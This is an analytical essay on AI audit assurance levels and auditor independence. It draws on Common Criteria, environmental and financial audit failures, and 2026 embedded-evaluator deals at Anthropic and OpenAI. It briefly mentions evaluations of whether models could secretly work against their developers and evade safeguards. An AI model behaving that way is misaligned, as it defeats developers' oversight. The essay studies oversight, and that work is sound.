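Critics argued that moving up the scale mainly produced more documents. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told GCN (2007) that evaluators were "testing the paperwork" and not the product. The process GAO described did include laboratory tests of the product against its security target, so GCN went too far in reporting that evaluations up to EAL4 did not examine the software itself.

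Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told GCN that even the highest levels required only that the code correspond closely to its specification, not that anyone search it for bugs. A buyer could therefore trust the design but not its implementation. Shapiro considered EAL6 and EAL7 promising but too little explored to justify confidence.

Mead was more positive about the upper levels, citing recent experience suggesting that they could be feasible and cost-effective. But that experience came from a single piece of security software, and most projects stayed between EAL1 and EAL3. In August 2006, about half of the 140 products under evaluation in the United States were at EAL2, according to slides on the Common Criteria Portal. Vendors who needed a certificate to sell to the government had little reason to buy more assurance than their customers demanded.

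The United States stopped issuing certificates by level in the early 2010s. Janine Pedersen, then NIAP's director, told Federal News Network that the levels were meant to be "a generic one-size-fits-all for any technology" and had become a paperwork exercise. Two laboratories could reach very different results for the same product if they chose to measure different things. NIAP replaced the levels with protection profiles, which set out the requirements and tests for one type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* also records the change. Certifiers in some other countries still use the levels.

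The criticism about paperwork applies less to the AAL scale, because its higher levels demand more direct evidence. But an AAL-2 auditor also reads safety cases, release checklists and decision records, and a company can employ people to write excellent ones. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. AI auditors could borrow protection profiles by agreeing on a set of tests for each common claim. A profile for "no undisclosed training run above the agreed size", for example, would state how much of the computing power an auditor must account for. Two auditors using it would be more likely to reach the same result.

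### When the next level pays for itself

A relying party should pay for the next level when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its added cost. Let *q* be the probability that the company's claim is false because of deceit, and let *d* be the additional share of such cases that the higher level would catch. If relying on the false claim would cause a loss *L*, and the higher level costs an extra *C*, the audit is worth buying when

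*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing by *q* × *d* gives the smallest loss that justifies the expense, *C*/(*q* × *d*).

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a claim is deceitful, and a $3 million audit would have a 70% chance of catching the deceit. The audit reduces the chance of relying on a deceitful claim by 0.005 × 0.7, or 0.35 percentage points. It pays for itself if relying on such a claim would cause a loss of more than $3 million/0.0035, or about $860 million. A bank that might lose $20 million from a faulty chatbot should not buy this audit on its own. A government that fears an attack on its electricity grid may find it cheap.

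All these inputs are invented, and the answer changes greatly with the assumed chance of deceit.

| Chance of deceit | Loss that justifies $3 million if the audit catches 70% | Loss that justifies it if the audit catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $8.6 billion | $30 billion |
| 0.5% | $860 million | $3 billion |
| 5% | $86 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $43 million | $150 million |

Nobody has measured how often AI developers deceive auditors, so reasonable people could choose any row in the table. The last row matches the estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Much of that fraud would have no counterpart in an AI safety audit, so 10% is probably too high for a lie about a dangerous model. But a developer under pressure to release a model before its rivals do could be more tempted to lie than an average company.

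This uncertainty matters most for losses between about $40 million and $30 billion. The audit is worth buying in every row if the loss could reach $100 billion, and in no row if the loss is $10 million. A government worried about a catastrophe can therefore decide whether to buy the audit without knowing how honest AI companies are, if it believes the audit would catch a useful share of the deceit.

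The 70% share in the example is a guess with little evidence behind it, because none of the experiments with planted faults involved a deceptive company. If the true share were zero, the price would not be justified however large the potential loss.

#### Paying for the difference

The rule applies to the step between two levels, because a relying party that already has a cheaper audit is buying only the improvement. Suppose relying on a false claim would cost $1 billion and the chance of deceit is 0.5%. A $1 million audit detects 40% of deceit, and a $3 million audit detects 70%.

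| Choice | Added cost | Added share caught | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper audit instead of none | $1 million | 40% | $2 million |
| Dearer audit instead of the cheaper one | $2 million | 30% | $1.5 million |
| Dearer audit instead of none | $3 million | 70% | $3.5 million |

The relying party would do better to choose the cheaper audit, because the more expensive one costs $2 million more and prevents only $1.5 million more in expected loss. Someone who compared the more expensive audit only with no audit would still buy it, because it prevents more loss than it costs.

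A relying party that worries only about hidden training runs gains almost nothing by moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. AAL-3 could still be worth buying, so it may be sensible to skip AAL-2.

#### What the simple rule leaves out

Auditors who search for deceit also find honest errors, which are probably more common. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a material error that would cost $50 million, and the $3 million audit would catch an extra 20% of such errors. Catching them would save an average of $1 million, so finding deceit only has to be worth the other $2 million. The audit is then worthwhile if deceit would cost at least about $570 million, rather than $860 million.

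False alarms, by contrast, make the audit harder to justify. If the audit wrongly accuses 1% of honest companies, and each accusation delays a product at a cost of $100 million, the expected cost of false alarms is about $1 million. If we leave out the benefit from catching honest errors, the smallest loss that justifies the audit rises to about $1.1 billion. An auditor can avoid much of this cost by investigating an alarm quietly before anyone stops a release.

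The rule also counts only deceit that the auditor catches. It omits the value of deterring some companies from cheating, which an audit may do, as the earlier deterrence formula describes. On the other hand, *L* should include only the losses that people can still prevent once they have the auditor's report. If a company has already released a dangerous model's weights, for example, discovering the lie will not reverse the release.

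Many relying parties can share one audit. If 200 banks each stand to lose $5 million from the same false claim, each gains only $17,500 from the $3 million audit in the first example. Together they gain $3.5 million, so the audit is worth buying for the group even though no bank would commission it alone. A regulator or an insurer that adds up the losses would therefore often choose a higher level than any single customer.

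### Fees, scarce auditors and delay

The fees are trivial for the largest developers. If the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips rents each one for $2 an hour, its computing bill is $4.8 million a day, and a $3 million audit costs about as much as 15 hours of computing. Such a company could afford AAL-4 even if it cost ten times as much as AAL-3, so the fee alone would be a weak reason to object.

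Qualified people are harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of technical experts, many of whom hold shares in frontier AI companies. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, which shrinks the pool further. As one compromise, they suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

AVERI plans a budget of about $6.5 million a year. With the same budget, an auditor could carry out between 10 and 21 AAL-1 audits a year, up to six AAL-2 audits, or one AAL-3 audit at $5 million. If the AAL-3 audit took up most of the available experts, they couldn't look for careless mistakes at other developers, and that loss would have to be weighed along with the audit's price.

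NIAP shows how slowly such a shortage can ease. It relied on staff called validators to check the laboratories' work, and in the 2005 fiscal year it lost about ten of them. GAO reported that new validators took 12 to 24 months to become proficient. Five to seven new products arrived each month, and by February 2006 there were 142 under evaluation, about two years' worth of arrivals. If governments required AAL-2 audits before enough auditors existed, developers would probably face a similar queue.

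Delay can cost far more than the audit fee. If a new model earned $5 million a day, a company that waited four weeks for an auditor would forgo $140 million of revenue, though it might recover some of it later. Delay also hurts customers. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought NIAP-evaluated products, ten told GAO that the products on the approved list were not the most current versions. Some of those older versions may have lacked security improvements that the vendor had already made.

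Higher assurance does not have to cause longer delays. NIAP wanted vendors to submit finished products, and its director told GCN that the length of the process was "a huge problem". After the reform, evaluators approved two of Samsung's Galaxy phones before they went on sale. An AAL-3 auditor who already works with a developer could follow a training run from the beginning and need little extra time before the launch. An AAL-1 auditor who arrives when the model is ready may delay the launch for weeks, even though the audit costs much less.

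Smaller developers have the strongest complaint about cost. An AAL-1 audit would take 1.5% to 3% of the budget of a company that spends $20 million a year, but at most 0.006% for one that spends $10 billion. The smaller company is also less likely to have staff who can prepare evidence full-time. Large firms dominated NIAP's list of approved products, according to Federal News Network, though they may also have made most of the products agencies wanted.

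Brundage and colleagues limit this burden by recommending AAL-2 only for the most advanced developers. Repeat audits should also cost less, since GAO found that vendors who kept their documents up to date completed later evaluations faster. But if large customers start requiring AAL-2 from their suppliers, smaller developers will have to pay for it or lose the business, even if their models aren't dangerous enough to justify the expense.

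## Whether a stated level tells outsiders how far to trust an audit

A customer who pays for an AAL-2 audit gets several months of work, gray-box access and direct evidence. The label on the finished report describes that plan, but the customer can't tell from the label whether the auditor carried out the plan carefully or was free to publish findings that the company disliked.

That freedom can matter more than the depth of the audit. Suppose one developer in ten has a serious fault in its safeguards, and a thorough auditor would find 80% of such faults while a quicker one would find 50%. If both publish everything they find, a clean report from the thorough auditor lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%, and one from the quicker auditor lowers it to about 5%. Now suppose the thorough auditor wants another contract from the company and drops half of its bad findings. It then reports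 only 40% of the faults, and its clean report lowers the chance only to about 6%. The relying party would learn more from the quicker auditor, although the thorough one could truthfully state a higher level.

### When plants chose and paid their own auditors

Economists have tested how much this kind of dependence matters for environmental auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

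Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's readings (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

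Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent readings showed that 59% did. So at least 52% of plants were over the limit but had a clean report, and more than half of the clean reports were false. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

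The researchers changed the assignment, the pay and the checking together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

The back-checks also worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. An AI auditor's test results can be checked in the same way, since another team can run the same questions on the same version of a model. But a second team can't easily repeat an interview with a nervous employee, or measure whether managers take safety seriously. So back-checks would keep auditors honest about their experiments more easily than about their judgements of a company.

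The Gujarat auditors could have found the truth with the instruments they carried, and many chose not to report it. A central fund would help with that problem in AI audits, but it would not help an honest auditor whom the company had deceived.

### Enron and Wirecard

Both problems have occurred in financial auditing. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen removed him from his role in overseeing the Enron work after Enron complained. Investors reading the clean audit reports could not know that he had objected.

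EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, apparently failed to obtain the evidence. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money. EY called the affair an elaborate fraud by several parties and said that even very robust procedures may not uncover collusion. Germany's audit regulator nevertheless fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

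Andersen and EY had both given reasonable assurance, the higher of the accountants' two levels. An investor who looked only at the level could not have told these audits from good ones.

Inspections suggest that audits fairly often fall short of their stated level, though usually less seriously. In 2023, staff of the PCAOB, the American audit overseer, found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on financial controls. The PCAOB selects some audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. The accounts may also have been correct in most of these cases, but every auditor had claimed to have enough evidence.

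### What people think an audit guarantees

When a company fails soon after a clean audit report, the public usually asks why the auditors did not foresee the failure, and the auditors answer that this was never their job. Porter (1993), in *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, divided this expectations gap into three parts. People may expect something that no auditor could reasonably provide, they may expect something reasonable that the standards don't require, or the auditor may fail to do what the standards require.

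All of these could happen with an AI audit. A bank that reads an AAL-1 report as proof that the developer told the truth expects too much of a few weeks' work. If the standard let an auditor skip an inexpensive check, such as confirming that the tested model is the one on sale, the bank could fairly blame the standard. If an AAL-2 auditor signed its report without making that check, the auditor would be at fault.

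A clear label can correct the bank's mistaken expectation, but it won't fix a weak standard or a careless audit. It may also make a careless audit harder to notice, because the report will carry the same label as a careful audit's.

### Paying, accrediting and checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want disclosure rules, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them depend less on the companies they audit.

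A central fund like the one in Gujarat would be an obvious option. If five developers each paid $1.2 million into it, the fund could buy a $1 million audit for each of them and have a second team repeat one of the five, chosen at random. Neither the developers nor the auditors would know in advance which one. Randomly assigning auditors to developers would be harder to copy. Gujarat has enough engineers to supply interchangeable auditors, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them specialise in biology or in reading a model's internal states.

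Some evaluators don't take fees. According to *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company to grant it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies and that this influenced the project. It allowed companies to leave the pilot silently and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. The public version leaves out some details that supported the report's main claims, without an explicit note. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. Because auditors need access, paying them from a neutral fund would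 remove only part of their dependence on companies, unless the law also gave them a right of access.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation's independence, access and transparency. Evaluators can cite such a standard when a company offers worse terms, and readers can ask which conditions an evaluation failed to meet. But evaluators who refuse poor terms may lose the work to others who accept them.

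Accreditation would make refusal easier, because an auditor that gave way could lose its licence. The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues recommend would have several tiers and specialist endorsements. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would sit above the programme. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also ask companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality. The PCAOB's inspectors were still finding many unsupported opinions two decades after it was founded, which shows that such a body is useful but does not guarantee good audits.

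### What governments ask for

Few legal texts come close to requiring all this. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a civil liberties group, describes a growing number of American proposals for independent assessment and warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. A law can therefore require a developer to hire an assessor without ensuring that the assessor learns much.

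California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 on AI certification and auditing. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then have used the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. That would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, and to seek it from a lenient certifier, so the scheme's value would depend on how closely the state supervised the certifiers. Under an early version of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report auditors' misconduct to it. Both bills predate the four AI Assurance Levels, and neither early version set out how much access an auditor needed for a given degree of confidence or required auditors to rule out deception.

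The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about testing. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. They also agree to give these evaluators enough time, information and access, which can include access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Signatories may skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluators.

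The code covers evaluations of models, not inspections of the whole company, and does not require outside evaluators to establish whether the developer is lying. The AI Act leaves that to the regulator. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a developer that supplies misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk. The threat of a fine matters only if somebody discovers the false statement.

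On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this voluntary agreement, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check them, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet its terms with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her point is fair.

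### METR's team at Anthropic

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more demanding promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The first negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible.

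On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier reviews, when Anthropic could have blocked publication.

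Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company set out four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Its other evaluators do not yet meet all four. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

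Independence is most doubtful in the case of Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should serve as an embedded evaluator while doing other significant business with the same AI company. The arrangement clearly resembles Andersen's with Enron, though a commercial tie creates a temptation without proving that anyone will yield to it.

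METR's team has a different weakness, its small size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks, the comparison Anthropic uses, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can still follow up a suspicion anywhere they have access, but they could not support the claim that they have missed nothing material.

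### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links them to the White House accord. The agreements are narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised and differ a good deal from one another.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect this. They will examine selected models, training data, monitoring records and flagged behaviour, and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms come from the parties' announcements, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI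 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The rule on interviews is more troubling. Apollo may publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor interviews staff partly to test what the company says. Under this rule, an employee's account that contradicts the company may stay unpublished unless the company confirms it, and then readers are again relying on the company's word. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

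METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample versions of the model and the training records. OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The two organisations intend to follow this review with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

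Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is hardly an auditor in this arrangement. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He compares the arrangement to contract work and notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

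Critics have objected mainly to the limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Outsiders can therefore read formal documents but can't see how staff discuss a test that goes wrong.

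OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request company statements on things they learned informally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The reply is reasonable for a pilot, but it does not explain why the November contracts were so much narrower than the September promise, when Anthropic had shown in October that an AI company could grant more.

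### Three dismissals

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and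 denies sharing any. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are private, and said that the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said that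 the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have evidence that it cannot publish. But the remaining employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure what they may tell an evaluator. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, some employees will probably say less. An auditor could reduce this harm by getting written rules that protect staff who answer its questions, and by interviewing them without a manager present. In October METR asked developers to allow such interviews.

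### The arrangements on the four-level scale

None of the published terms for these arrangements includes an AAL, so the levels in the table are estimates. They are based on comparing the terms with the definitions by Brundage and colleagues, with each arrangement's level limited by its weakest feature. Neither the companies nor the evaluators have made or endorsed these estimates.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Deception by the company | Closest level |
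|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Enough to test the model, possibly with fewer safeguards | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Left to the regulator | AAL-1 |
| White House accord | Largely for the company to decide | Not defined | No defined duty to test for it | None |
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No fee and no veto, but narrow redactions | Not a stated aim, though the team could notice it | AAL-2 at most |
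| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Outside the task | AAL-1 at most |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models and records, approved staff | Redactions, and attestation of what staff say | Outside the task, which concerns deceptive models | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| OpenAI and METR | One large training run | METR sets priorities within the run | Outside the task | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
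| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models and alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models | Outside the task | AAL-1 |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Outside the task | Not an audit |

METR's position at Anthropic is the hardest to assign to a level. Its access to staff and systems comes close to AAL-3, but it cannot see the models' architecture, and its team is far smaller than AAL-3 calls for. The AAL-2 rating also assumes that the team stays for months and collects most of its evidence directly. METR's first reports should show whether both assumptions hold.

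The arrangements for OpenAI concentrate on whether its models deceive people, an important question on which Apollo has more relevant experience than almost anyone. But the assessors will study it using evidence that OpenAI selects, so a reassuring answer will be of little use to a relying party who doubts the company's candour.

By late November 2026, no published audit appeared to have claimed AAL-2 or AAL-3. METR's arrangement suggests that the access required for AAL-2 was feasible by October, a few months later than Brundage and colleagues had forecast. There has been less progress on the rest of the definition, which calls for accredited firms, since the announcements mention no accreditation. The forecast was therefore missed on a strict reading, though it was nearly right if only access counts. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are forecast for 2027, but a six-person team would have to grow a great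 deal in a few months to meet the AAL-3 date.

### Whether labels give false comfort

Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for a broad endorsement. A numbered scale could make this worse, because a buyer may remember "AAL-2" and forget that the auditor assumed the company was honest. Companies would advertise the number, and an auditor who wanted more business could apply the definitions generously. Nobody currently has the authority to withdraw a level from an audit that did not meet its definition.

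The reply is that people already use vaguer labels. OpenAI calls both a six-week review by Transluce and a four-month investigation by Apollo "embedded assessments". Altman's phrase "employee-like access" led outsiders to expect something the contracts did not provide, and they found out only by comparing the terms line by line. If OpenAI had promised AAL-2 in September, critics could have compared the November agreements with a published definition.

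Without a stated level, people relying on an audit would also have to work out the auditor's assumptions themselves, and most lack the expertise. On balance, an audit without a level is more misleading than one with a level, if the label states the audit's main assumption. Readers might mistake a bare "AAL-1" on a product page for a guarantee, but "AAL-1: we relied on the company's statements" is hard to misread that way.

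Gujarat's experience suggests that outsiders should not rely on a level's wording alone. The regulator there had defined exactly what auditors should measure, yet more than half of the clean reports on particulates were false. AI auditors that state a level should therefore also disclose who chose them, who paid them, what the company could remove from the report, and whether anyone else repeated part of the work. Outsiders can check most of these facts without technical knowledge.
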